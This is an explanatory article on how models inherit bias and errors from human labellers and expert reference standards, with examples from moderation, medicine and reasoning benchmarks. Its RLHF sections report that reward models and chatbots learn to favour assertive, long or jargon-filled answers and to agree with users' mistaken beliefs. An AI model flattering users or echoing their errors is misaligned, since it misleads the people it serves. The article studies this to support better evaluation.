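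The search for tweets for the smaller collection started from a list of hate-speech terms, some of which speakers of the dialect may use harmlessly, so the correlation could come partly from the choice of tweets. A model can also learn a bias from correct labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, describes a 2018 finding that words for social identities become false signals of toxicity when they appear disproportionately in abusive training examples.

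Sap and colleagues obtained better evidence about the annotators by asking separate groups of workers, under different instructions, whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. With ordinary instructions, workers answered yes for 42.5% of the tweets in African American English. The share fell to 33.1% when workers were told the dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. The tweets were the same, so the original labels depended partly on what the annotators had in mind. The experiment does not establish which answers were right, though, and some workers may have become more lenient to avoid seeming prejudiced.

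In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five datasets, and all of them predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for tweets in African American English. Changing the racial mix of annotators may not be enough to fix this bias. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators' race did not affect their ratings of the dialect, but those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate it as toxic.

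### Labels that answer a different question

A school that bans fried food might want a model to check photographs of meals. A developer could ask annotators whether each meal breaks the rule, or ask only whether it contains fried food and have a computer apply the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that these two methods give different answers.

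The researchers wrote four rules, covering office clothing, school meals, dogs in flats and online comments. Each rule prohibited three features. For each rule, they collected 2,000 images or comments. Twenty people said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Another 20 people saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. The answers about features produced more violations than the direct judgments under all four rules. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs.

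The researchers trained models on each set of labels and tested them on people's direct judgements of new items. Models trained on the descriptive labels were less accurate and more often predicted violations where people saw none. Using these labels lowered accuracy as much as adding 20% to 40% label noise. For comments, switching to direct judgements raised accuracy by 5.5 points, while using a larger model with the descriptive labels raised it by 2.1 points.

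As in the skin cancer experiment, the items were the same and only the labels differed, but here both sets of labels came from ordinary workers doing what the researchers asked. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people judging whether a rule was broken give the benefit of the doubt in close cases, because a wrong decision could harm someone. The gap remained when a third group learned the purpose of the judgements but not the rule, so missing context does not explain it.

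The model's harshness is an error inherited from its labels, but the labellers would often not make it if someone asked them about the rule. They could therefore catch mistakes that came from their own answers. Zewe reports in *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations* that the researchers wanted to repeat the experiment with experts such as doctors and lawyers, who may respond differently.

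### What people overvalue in a chatbot's answer

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict these preferences, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If these people prefer confident but wrong answers, the chatbot could learn to give them.

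Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how a confident tone affects people's ability to spot mistakes. They instructed language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and asked crowd workers to look for factual errors, with permission to use Google or Wikipedia. The researchers checked a sample themselves:

| Tone of the answers | Answers in which crowd workers reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
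|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Workers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' error rates are rough because they checked only 300 answers across all the styles tested, but the gap between their rate and the workers' rate for authoritative answers is too large to be explained by sampling error. Workers also tended to rate more assertive answers higher for quality, with a correlation of 0.68.

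Llama 2, a chatbot trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers were rated similarly. Hosking and colleagues call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

For several other features, researchers have measured the preferences of people and reward models on the same answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length. Three people judged each pair, and so did four reward models. The table shows how often each group preferred the answer with more of the feature:

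| Feature | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Technical jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Lists and other structure | about 90% | about 90% |
| Agreement and flattery | about 50% | slightly less than people |

The human figures for length and jargon come from about 90 pairs each, so they could be off by eight to ten points, but the gaps are much larger. The reward models favoured longer answers, although people usually preferred shorter ones. The models differed from the human majority on 39% of pairs, on average, across all the features tested, including vagueness.

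The reward models chose flattering answers roughly as often as people did, but were not much better than chance at predicting which flattering answers people would choose. They disagreed with people on about 41% of the flattery pairs, while two judges who each chose the flattering answer at random half the time would disagree on 50%.

To find the source of these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, 54.4% of the time. Annotators may have chosen answers with jargon for the expertise that came with it rather than for the jargon itself. A reward model could learn the association and then reward jargon that adds nothing. The people who judged the new pairs were not the annotators who had labelled the training data, so the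 table compares the models with other people, not with their own labellers.

Annotators' preferences also vary with where developers recruit them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) analysed seven preference datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, which annotators in two of the other datasets disliked. Users of LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers.

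### Copying a bias and enlarging it

A model copies a bias if its predictions are as biased as its labels, and enlarges it if they are more biased. In automated essay scoring, for example, if raters score every essay one point too low, a model trained to predict their scores will copy their severity and also be about one point too low on average. If the raters avoid extreme scores, the model will avoid them even more, because a model that minimises squared error keeps its predictions close to the average when the score is uncertain. If its scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the raters' scores, they will typically be spread only 80% as widely. As with the eye-disease grades, a developer could largely correct both biases by rescaling the model's scores, but rescaling would not correct a bias that changes how the model ranks the essays.

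RLHF can enlarge a bias even when the reward model has copied it exactly. Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a bias that raises the probability of a rater preferring one of two responses from 0.50 to 0.53. Such a bias acts as a systematic error if many raters share it. Suppose response A agrees with a user's false belief, response B corrects it, and the two are otherwise equally good. If raters prefer A 53% of the time, the reward model learns a score difference of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, in A's favour.

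The chatbot's training then acts on that difference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version in which the chatbot seeks high rewards but pays a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. In a case with two possible answers, the result is

new odds of A = old odds of A × e^(β·(r_A − r_B))

where β measures how strongly training pursues reward. If the chatbot originally gave each answer half the time, it will give A 53% of the time when β is 1, which matches the raters. When β is 10, it will give A about 77% of the time, and when β is 30, about 97%. The raters' preference is as weak as before, but the chatbot now acts on it almost every time. Lowering a language model's temperature has the same mathematical effect.

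If the original chatbot is nearly certain of its answer, the change is small. Where the reward model favours correct answers, stronger optimisation also strengthens that preference. To see which preference was more common, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the responses that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average.

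The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the chatbot agreed with users' mistakes more often on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. The chatbot also agreed with mistakes more often after RLHF than before it.

These tests measured the reward models, not the annotators who supplied their labels, so the link from biased labels to a biased reward is a theoretical result here. Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators might favour agreement because they find it more supportive, even when they know the user is wrong, or because they share the user's misconception. They expect shared misconceptions to be a worse problem when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, but did not test this.

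Changing the labels gives more direct evidence of where a bias came from. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in the LMArena data and found a 37% gain in safety with no loss of general performance, which suggests that the original votes had been making models less safe. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected answer was longer, vaguer or had more jargon. The reward models' preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%, but their preference for length fell only from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above the human rate of 33.7%. This correction does not show that the original annotators caused the bias, just as the fine-tuning that weakened extrapolation in forecasts did not show where that bias came from.

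## Case-by-case comparisons of human and machine mistakes

A model can have the same average bias as people and still make different mistakes. *CogBattery* (2026) gives an example from a memory task, one of 13 psychology tasks that it adapted for 54 language models. Participants see a series of items and say whether each one matches the item a fixed number of steps earlier. Lures, which match an item at the wrong distance, cause false alarms in people and did so in the models too. But on ordinary items, the models' false-alarm rate was about 26 percentage points higher than people's.

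A more direct method is to give people and a model the same cases and compare their answers one at a time. Researchers mark each answer against a reference standard and usually calculate error consistency.

Case-by-case comparisons measure how much human and model errors overlap, but cannot by themselves show whether the model learned its errors from the experts. Shared difficulty or missing information can raise error consistency without any copying, and an expert's random errors can keep it low even when the model does copy the expert. It therefore helps to know how much two experts' errors overlap.

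### Distorted pictures

Li and colleagues asked 19 people to sort distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as dog, boat and chair, and tested 58 models on the same task. One distortion rebuilt each picture from small tiles, and another covered most of the object with patches from other images. Error consistency between models and people ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45, although the paper's main text says 0 to 0.4. Researchers had found similar values for older models, so large gains in accuracy since then have not made models' errors more like people's. Some models could classify an object that was almost completely hidden, probably by using what remained of the background.

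No two people in this experiment saw the same picture, so the overlap between people's mistakes can't be measured from it. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, measured that overlap by reanalysing an older collection in which four people had judged the pictures at each level of each distortion. They grouped the distortions by how much each reduced human accuracy, so they could compare, for example, a given amount of blur with a given loss of contrast.

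When people misread pictures, their errors overlapped more with other people's than with almost any model's. Models trained on pictures paired with text came closest to people under both moderate and severe distortion, but none reached the overlap between people. Part of this gap may arise because unequal accuracy limits error consistency, and two people usually differ less in accuracy than a person and a model do.

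The researchers also compared which wrong answers people and models gave. Under moderate distortion, several models chose the same wrong category as a person almost as often as another person did, so some pictures seem to lead people and models to the same wrong answer. At low contrast, however, people often misclassified the same pictures but seldom chose the same wrong category.

The models in these experiments probably did not inherit the errors they share with people. The people who labelled or captioned the training pictures mostly saw them undistorted, so their labels would not contain the mistakes people make when a picture is hard to see. The overlap must come mainly from pictures that are hard for both people and models, and from similar use of visual clues, so an error consistency as high as 0.45 can arise with little or no copying.

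### Physicians and language models

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) compared physicians with five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 2,133 written cases from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. The models had learned from general text, not from a set of labelled cases. Physicians had submitted 40,762 answers, each listing one or more diagnoses in order of likelihood, and the researchers asked each model for its five most likely diagnoses. An answer counted as a miss if the correct diagnosis was not among the first five.

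A single physician missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, five physicians together in 22%, and the models in 34% to 54%. The table shows how often one side caught what the other had missed:

| Who missed the diagnosis | Who could have caught it | Share of misses caught |
|---|---|---|
| A language model | One physician | 30–38% |
| A language model | Five physicians together | 55–65% |
| One physician | A language model | 31–51% |
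| Five physicians together | A language model | 17–32% |

If the errors had been unrelated, individual physicians would have been right on 51% of the cases a model missed, matching their overall accuracy. They were right on only 30% to 38%, so the errors overlapped more than expected by chance. Error consistency, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.3 between one physician and either the most or the least accurate model. It is slightly higher, about 0.36, between the most accurate model and the pooled opinions of five physicians, as expected if pooling removes some random error.

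Despite this overlap, physicians and models each caught many of the other's misses, so combining their answers improved accuracy. The researchers gave a diagnosis one point for each list that ranked it first, half a point for second place, a third for third place and so on. They gave more weight to more accurate sources. Ignoring the weights, suppose a physician ranks the correct diagnosis, pneumonia, first, while one model ranks asthma first and pneumonia second, and another ranks bronchitis first and pneumonia second. Pneumonia gets 1 + ½ + ½ = 2 points and the others get one each, so the combined answer is correct even though both models ranked a wrong diagnosis first.

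Now suppose both models rank asthma first, and the physician ranks it second. Asthma gets 2½ points and beats pneumonia. Like a majority vote, the panel corrects mistakes when its members make different ones, but not when they make the same one. Medicine has thousands of possible diagnoses, so wrong answers can differ more easily than in a choice between benign and malignant.

Adding one physician improved every model's results, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Adding either of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Including even the least accurate model, which did worse than the average physician, usually helped a little.

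These results may overstate the benefit in practice. The platform's editors chose cases partly for their educational value, so they may have left out many routine ones. Each case's author supplied the reference diagnosis and a board of medical professionals checked it, so these diagnoses could reflect a mistaken belief that nearly all physicians share. Newer models, which Zöller and colleagues did not test, may leave physicians fewer misses to catch.

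### Heart rhythms

In *Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection and Classification in Ambulatory Electrocardiograms*, Hannun, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) studied a network trained on expert labels. The training data were 91,232 recordings from a wearable monitor, each with its heart rhythms marked by one technician. For the test, committees of three cardiologists agreed on the rhythms in 328 other recordings, and six more cardiologists individually labelled each recording.

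Hannun and colleagues tabulated how often the network and the individual cardiologists mistook each heart rhythm for another. The two tables were similar. For example, both the network and the cardiologists tended to confuse supraventricular tachycardia with atrial fibrillation, and junctional rhythm, in which the heartbeat starts from an unusual place, with a normal rhythm. The researchers concluded that the network "appears to recapitulate the misclassifications made by individual cardiologists".

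This is limited evidence of copying because the tables compare mistakes by type of rhythm, not by individual recording. If the network and a cardiologist each mistook 20% of junctional rhythms for normal ones, they could have done so on entirely different recordings. The network also learned from technicians' labels, and the researchers did not report whether the technicians made the same mistakes as the cardiologists.

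Missing information could explain much of the similarity between the human and machine mistakes. Each recording lasted 30 seconds and came from a single lead, whereas a standard hospital recording uses 12 leads. The cardiologists who labelled the test recordings agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

The reference standard was uncertain too. Ventricular tachycardia and the milder idioventricular rhythm differ only in whether the heart beats faster or slower than 100 times a minute. The network labeled 16 recordings as ventricular tachycardia when the committee had not. The committee had labeled ten of these as idioventricular rhythm, but in seven of the ten the heart rate reached 100 beats a minute at times, so the network's answer was reasonable.

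### Tumours and nerve signals

Two small 2026 studies compared doctors with models trained on outcome labels. In *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a network to judge from CT scans whether a rectal tumour had grown through the muscle of the bowel wall, in which case the patient may need treatment before surgery. The labels came from pathologists' examinations of the tumours after surgery, although radiologists had outlined the tumours on the scans.

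On 46 new patients, the radiologists were right 38 times and the network 37 times. Seven of the radiologists' eight errors were overstaging, meaning that they judged the tumour more advanced than it was. The network overstaged four tumours and understaged five. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were being cautious when a scan was unclear. A network trained on pathology results would not be expected to learn that caution, so the difference is consistent with theory. But with only 17 errors in total, it could also be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.13).

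The study's figures for shared errors are inconsistent. The radiologists and the network reportedly agreed on 35 patients, which implies three shared errors. But 33 of those 35 answers are also reported as correct, which leaves only two. Error consistency is about 0.21 with three shared errors and 0.06 with two. Chance alone would produce an average of 1.6 shared errors, so neither count is good evidence of overlap.

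Yoo, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning outperforms physicians in myopathy and neuropathy classification*, found a clearer difference. They trained a network to distinguish muscle disease, nerve disease and normal function from the electrical signals that a needle picks up in a contracting muscle. The labels were the patients' confirmed diagnoses, based on biopsies for muscle disease and on symptoms, nerve tests and MRI scans for nerve disease. Specialists also reviewed the needle signals when they confirmed the diagnoses, so the labels were not completely independent of expert readings. Six physicians then classified 50 of the patients from the signals alone:

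| Patients' diagnosis | Physicians right | Network right |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle disease | 46% | 81% |
| Nerve disease | 79% | 61% |
| Normal | 32% | 70% |

The physicians diagnosed nerve disease in 64% of the normal patients. The network classified 70% of these patients correctly, so it made this mistake in at most 30% of them and did not share the physicians' bias. The physicians had none of the clinical information they would normally use, and might have made this mistake less often with it.

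Yoo and colleagues also looked for signals on which one side was consistently right and the other consistently wrong. They trained nine versions of the network and counted an answer as consistent if at least eight versions or five physicians gave it. The physicians were consistently wrong on three signals that the network got right, and the network was consistently wrong on ten that the physicians got right. The network made more of these consistent mistakes even though it was more accurate than the physicians. Its versions tended to repeat each other's errors, while the physicians often disagreed. These counts leave out signals that both sides got wrong, so they do not measure how much the two sides' errors overlap.

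### Reasoning problems

For general reasoning, the evidence is mixed. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote short questions that most people should find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept only questions that at least one of five leading models had got wrong at least once. Four people answered each of 315 questions without tools, and the researchers then tested 18 models on 136 of them.

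People did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions, at 76%, and best on questions about pictures, at 84%. The models had the opposite strengths, scoring 98% on the mathematical questions and 83% on the pictures. Across 19 narrower subcategories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly reversed rankings. Among these subcategories, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had trouble counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy.

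The correlation compares categories, so it does not show whether people and models failed on the same questions. The two groups also answered different sets of questions, although the five models used to select the questions showed the same order of broad categories on all 315. Selecting questions that models had failed could also have distorted the comparison.

In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the models scored 89% on questions that all four people had answered correctly and 93% on questions that three of the four had. If the models and the people found the same questions hard, the models should have scored higher on the first group. But the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three people got right, so the remaining questions varied little in how hard people found them.

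Other experiments have found more similarity. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared the accuracy of people and language models item by item on everyday reasoning problems, including questions about the relative positions of things. Replacing a single word could make a problem easier or harder for both. People were only moderately consistent when they saw the same problem twice, with a correlation of 0.60 between attempts, so even a good model of human reasoning would not match their errors perfectly.

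LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, looked for the reasoning behind wrong answers to grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, the researchers had a language model edit a short program for the correct rule, and kept the edited versions that produced exactly that answer. They found such a program for about half of the wrong answers from both people and models.

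The edited programs suggest that people and models make similar kinds of mistakes. Both tend to choose a rule that is too simple or that explains only some of the examples. A person might always rotate the grid by half a turn when the correct rule is to find the rotation or reflection that fits the surrounding cells. The programs for people's wrong answers were 19% shorter than the correct programs on the main set of puzzles. The same editing procedure shortened the programs for correct answers by only 5%.

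Models do not necessarily learn such mistakes from human writing. LeGris and colleagues found that the amount of reasoning effort a model used predicted how far it simplified the rules. This suggests that people and models make similar mistakes partly because both accept a rule before fully checking it. They can also make the same kinds of mistake on different puzzles.

These findings may conflict less than they seem. Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that models fail and people find easy, so their test was likely to reveal differences. The other two studies did not select problems this way.

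### Whether expert labels increase the overlap

If models copy experts' mistakes, those trained on expert labels should share more errors with experts than other models do. The medical studies fit this expectation. Hannun and colleagues' network learned from technicians' labels and confused the same rhythms as cardiologists did, while the two networks trained on outcome labels did not share the doctors' main biases. But three studies of different diseases, two with about 50 test patients each, are not enough to establish a pattern, and none of them trained a second model on a different kind of label.

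Error consistency does not separate the two groups of models either. The table includes the skin cancer experiment by Hekler and colleagues, described earlier:

| Comparison | What the model learned from | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| People and image models, distorted pictures | Labels or captions, mostly for undistorted pictures | 0.15–0.45 |
| One physician and a language model, written cases | General text | about 0.3 |
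| Radiologists and a network, rectal cancer | Pathology results | 0.06 or 0.21 |
| Dermatologists' majority and a network, skin lesions | Dermatologists' majority | 0.45 |
| Dermatologists' majority and a network, skin lesions | Biopsies | 0.17 |

The network trained on dermatologists' opinions scored 0.45, but some image models that had little opportunity to copy people scored about the same. The rows also differ in how hard the cases were, how accurate the judges were, and whether the human answer came from one person or a majority, all of which affect the result.

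Only the two skin lesion rows allow a fair comparison, because they share the same images, dermatologists and kind of network. In those rows, expert labels increased the overlap between human and machine mistakes. Tsai and colleagues could run a similar test by training a second copy of their network on radiologists' judgements of the same training scans. If that copy overstaged tumours much more often than the original, the difference would have come from the labels.

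## Testing a model against the experts who trained it

The rectal cancer study scored its network against pathologists' findings. But many developers have only expert labels, so they train a model on most of them and keep the rest for testing. As MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* explains, the data used to train the model then also become the standard for measuring its accuracy. Such a test cannot reveal an error the model inherited from the experts, because the test labels contain the same error and the model's wrong answer counts as correct.

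In the earlier example, experts are right on 80% of type A cases but only 20% of type B cases, so a model that copies their more common answer is right on type A alone, or 90% of all cases. Compare this copying model with one that is always right, using a panel's majority vote as the reference standard:

| Experts on the panel | Copying model's score | Perfect model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 74% |
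| 3 | 90% | 82% |
| 11 | 99% | 89% |
| Very many | 100% | 90% |

The copying model scores higher every time, and its lead grows as the panel gets larger. Adding experts removes the random errors, which lower both models' scores, but not the systematic error on type B cases. If a developer corrected the copying model on half of the type B cases, its true accuracy would rise from 90% to 95%, but its score against a very large panel would fall from 100% to 95%.

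With two possible answers, the formula used earlier to count the skin cancer networks' shared errors can be rearranged to give the score:

score = a + d − 1 + 2w

where a is the model's true accuracy, d is the accuracy of the reference standard, and w is the share of cases that both get wrong. Two models with the same true accuracy can therefore score differently, and the one that shares more errors with the experts scores higher. This is how the skin cancer network trained on dermatologists' opinions outscored the more accurate one when dermatologists supplied the test answers.

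### Why high agreement is not enough

Experts who share a misconception can agree on wrong labels, although researchers often cite agreement among experts as evidence that their labels are right. In the example, two experts agree on 68% of cases of each type, even though they are usually right on type A and usually wrong on type B. If the misconception spread until 95% of experts misjudged type B, their agreement on those cases would rise to about 90%.

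*Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit Diagnosis* (2026) relies on agreement among experts to establish the correct diagnoses. Three senior specialists diagnosed each patient independently, without seeing the language models' answers. If all three agreed, their diagnosis became the reference standard. Otherwise, doctors from several specialties discussed the case. The three specialists' agreement on the main diagnosis had a kappa of 0.82, which the researchers took as confirmation that the standard was reliable. But nobody reviewed the unanimous diagnoses, so any mistake that all three specialists made stayed in the reference standard.

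Under the same procedure, three experts in the example would be unanimous on 52% of cases. Even if discussion settled all the remaining cases correctly, about 6% of all labels would still be wrong, most of them on type B.

*As if sand were stone* (2020) estimates that a majority vote of ten raters, each 81% accurate, can produce labels that are 95% accurate. It calls this estimate optimistic because the labels are less accurate when its assumptions fail. In an example where they fail, no panel of any size can exceed 90% accuracy.

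### Inferring reliability from agreement

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced a method that uses agreement among raters to estimate each rater's error rates without any correct answers. Researchers still use it to combine labels. In the original data, anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023, *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*).

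The calculation can start by treating the majority vote as the provisional answer for each case. It counts how often each rater departs from those answers, then uses these error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to reliable raters. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

Let πₖ be the share of cases whose true answer is k, and let θⱼ(l | k) be the chance that rater j answers l when the true answer is k. The method gives a set of ratings y₁, …, y_J for one case the probability

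P(y₁, …, y_J) = Σₖ πₖ · Πⱼ θⱼ(yⱼ | k)

The independence assumption is in the product, Πⱼ. Multiplying the raters' separate probabilities is valid only if, once the true answer is fixed, one rater's error does not make another's more likely. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that, under this assumption, a rater's answer depends on the case only through its true label. There could then be no kind of malignant mole that looks harmless to nearly everyone.

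In the example, each expert is wrong on 26% of cases overall. Ten experts would all be wrong on about one case in 93, nearly always a type B case. If their errors were independent, they would all be wrong on only about one case in 700,000.

The method would not detect this problem. With plentiful data, it can fit the experts' answers perfectly by treating their more common answer on each case as the truth, since each expert gives that answer 80% of the time on both types of case. It would estimate the experts' accuracy at 80%, when it is actually 74%. If the two answers are equally common overall and three experts agree on a case, the method would assign their answer a 98.5% probability of being correct, but such answers would be right only 89% of the time.

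Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, shows that the bias usually runs in this direction. Building on a 1988 result by Uebersax, Spencer explains that methods of this kind in effect choose the "truth" that makes the raters' error rates as low as possible. The proof requires that raters do no worse than guessing at the inferred answers, and that the real answers would not help to predict their ratings any further. Spencer also collected data for which the correct answers were available. In one set, 666 people took three hearing tests. In the other, 954 university graduates answered three questions about their worst grades, which researchers checked against university records. These are the results for the first test and the first question:

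| Error | Rate inferred from agreement | Rate against correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing test finds an impairment that is not there | 12.9% | 40.1% |
| Hearing test misses an impairment | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Graduate reports a D or F that is not on record | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Graduate fails to report a D or F | 2.1% | 26.2% |

Graduates who had forgotten a bad grade, or didn't want to admit it, presumably gave the same wrong answer to more than one question. Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, conclude that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when the independence assumption fails.

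Statisticians have developed versions that allow for dependent errors, and *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) tests one family of them in simulations. Choosing between versions is difficult. According to a summary by the US NIH, Albert and Dodd found that different assumptions about dependence lead to different estimates of the error rates, yet the data can seldom show which assumption is right. They also found that having correct answers for even a small percentage of cases makes the estimates insensitive to that choice.

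Dawid and Skene's method remains useful for identifying careless raters and the habits of individual raters. A 2023 simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that wrongly assuming independence biases the results but is still much better than treating one imperfect test as a gold standard.

### The gold standard paradox

Pathologists call one form of this problem the gold standard paradox. Software can measure features of a tissue sample that pathologists traditionally score by eye, and its developers usually validate it against an experienced pathologist's scores. Aeffner and colleagues (2017), in *The Gold Standard Paradox in Digital Image Analysis*, point out that laboratories use such software because it is more reproducible than a pathologist and avoids known biases of human vision. When the software corrects one of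 those biases, the correction shows up as an error in the comparison.

Developers often call expert labels "ground truth". According to the position paper *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction*, in remote sensing the term can mean a measurement taken on the ground, as opposed to an interpretation of an image taken from a distance. By that stricter definition, a biopsy could supply ground truth for a scan but a radiologist's reading could not.

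### A hospital tests five AI tools

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, spent 11 months observing how managers at a large US hospital evaluated AI tools for radiology. Most of the 23 managers were also practising radiologists. They chose five tools with high reported accuracy and tested each one on the hospital's own cases, using answers mostly from its own experts:

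| Tool's task | Developers' labels | Hospital's test answers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a child's bone age | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| Find urgent chest X-rays | Four radiologists' diagnoses | Consensus of two radiologists |
| Outline brain tumours | Experts' outlines, approved by a specialist | One specialist's outlines |
| Find cancer on mammograms | Biopsies | One radiologist's diagnoses |
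| Classify lumps on breast ultrasound | Biopsies, or diagnosis after one year | Mostly one radiologist's assessment |

All five tools did worse than the managers had expected. For the first three, part of the reported accuracy may have come from errors that the tools shared with their developers' experts, but the study does not separate this from other explanations. Doctors estimate bone age with different atlases and outline tumours by different methods, so two groups of experts can disagree without either being wrong. The brain tumour tool had also learned from research images of higher quality than the hospital's.

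The hospital judged the two breast cancer tools by a weaker standard than the developers' own. A tool trained on biopsies would be marked wrong whenever it was right and the radiologist was wrong. One manager said the mammogram tool had been wrong in many cases and the radiologist in many others.

The managers then began to question their own labels. When they projected one expert's outline of a brain tumour on a screen, they found patchy areas and could not agree on how to improve it. They also learned that experts labelling mammograms for the evaluation had worked without the patients' earlier images, to keep the comparison with the tool fair. Radiologists consider it malpractice to ignore earlier images in ordinary work, so these labels may contain errors the same experts would not make with patients.

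The hospital kept exploring the bone age, brain tumour and chest X-ray tools, partly because the managers thought their existing methods were poor or a false alarm would have minor consequences. The future of the two breast cancer tools was less clear, because the managers could not tell how accurate they were. Biopsies and long-term follow-up would have helped them find out, but the managers considered these too expensive and often unobtainable.

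### Tests that can reveal an inherited error

Even a few outcome labels can reveal the copying model's errors. It is wrong on 10% of cases, so a random sample of 30 cases with known outcomes has a 96% chance of including at least one error. If it were wrong on only 1% of cases, the tester would need about 300 cases for a similar chance. The tester can then check whether the experts made the same mistakes. To find out whether the model copied those mistakes, the tester would need a second model trained on better labels.

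Outcomes take time to collect. One of the hospital's managers said it takes at least a year to find out which negative mammogram results were wrong. Allegretto (2023), in *SIIM*, reports that Ziad Obermeyer, who co-led the knee pain research, needed several years to obtain data for a study of heart recordings. The sample must also be random, because doctors do not biopsy cancers they never suspected (the selective labels problem).

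Experts trained at another school or in another region are quicker to consult and may not share the first group's local habits. If the model scores lower against their answers, the tester knows that the two groups differ but not which is right, as the hospital's managers found. If the score stays the same, both groups may still have learned the same mistake from the same textbooks, as many American doctors did with the race adjustment for kidney function.

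Longer adjudication can correct oversights, such as the tiny lesions that doctors missed in the eye photographs. But it takes several specialists' time and cannot correct a mistaken belief they all share. It works better if they review some unanimous cases as well as the disputed ones.

A tester can also write cases with known answers, or collect old scans from patients whose doctors discovered the disease only later. This takes little work once someone suspects a particular error, but it is unlikely to reveal an error that nobody has thought of. Another risk with published cases is that a language model's training data may have included the answers. Obermeyer said there was no chance that developers had kept medical board questions out of their training data.

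Rechecking only the cases on which the model and the experts disagree takes the least work. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) list a version of this, called discrepant analysis, among the methods researchers use when no error-free test exists. If the model is right in most disagreements, as the best image models were when they disagreed with ImageNet's labels, it has avoided many of the experts' errors.

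But this check cannot find the errors that the model copied, because the model and the experts agree on those cases. In the example, the copying model disagrees with a single expert on 20% of cases and is right in 90% of those. After rechecking them, a tester would conclude that the model is 98% accurate, because the 8% of cases on which both were wrong would still count as correct.

The remedy is to recheck some of the agreements too. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, give similar advice to developers who trust a language model's answer if it stays the same when they reword the question. In their tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent. They recommend measuring the error rate on a small sample with known correct answers before relying on consistency, and reporting how many errors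 remain among the consistent answers. In the example, one in ten of the agreements between the copying model and a single expert is wrong, so rechecking 50 at random would uncover about five shared errors.

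## When the system and its overseer fail on the same cases

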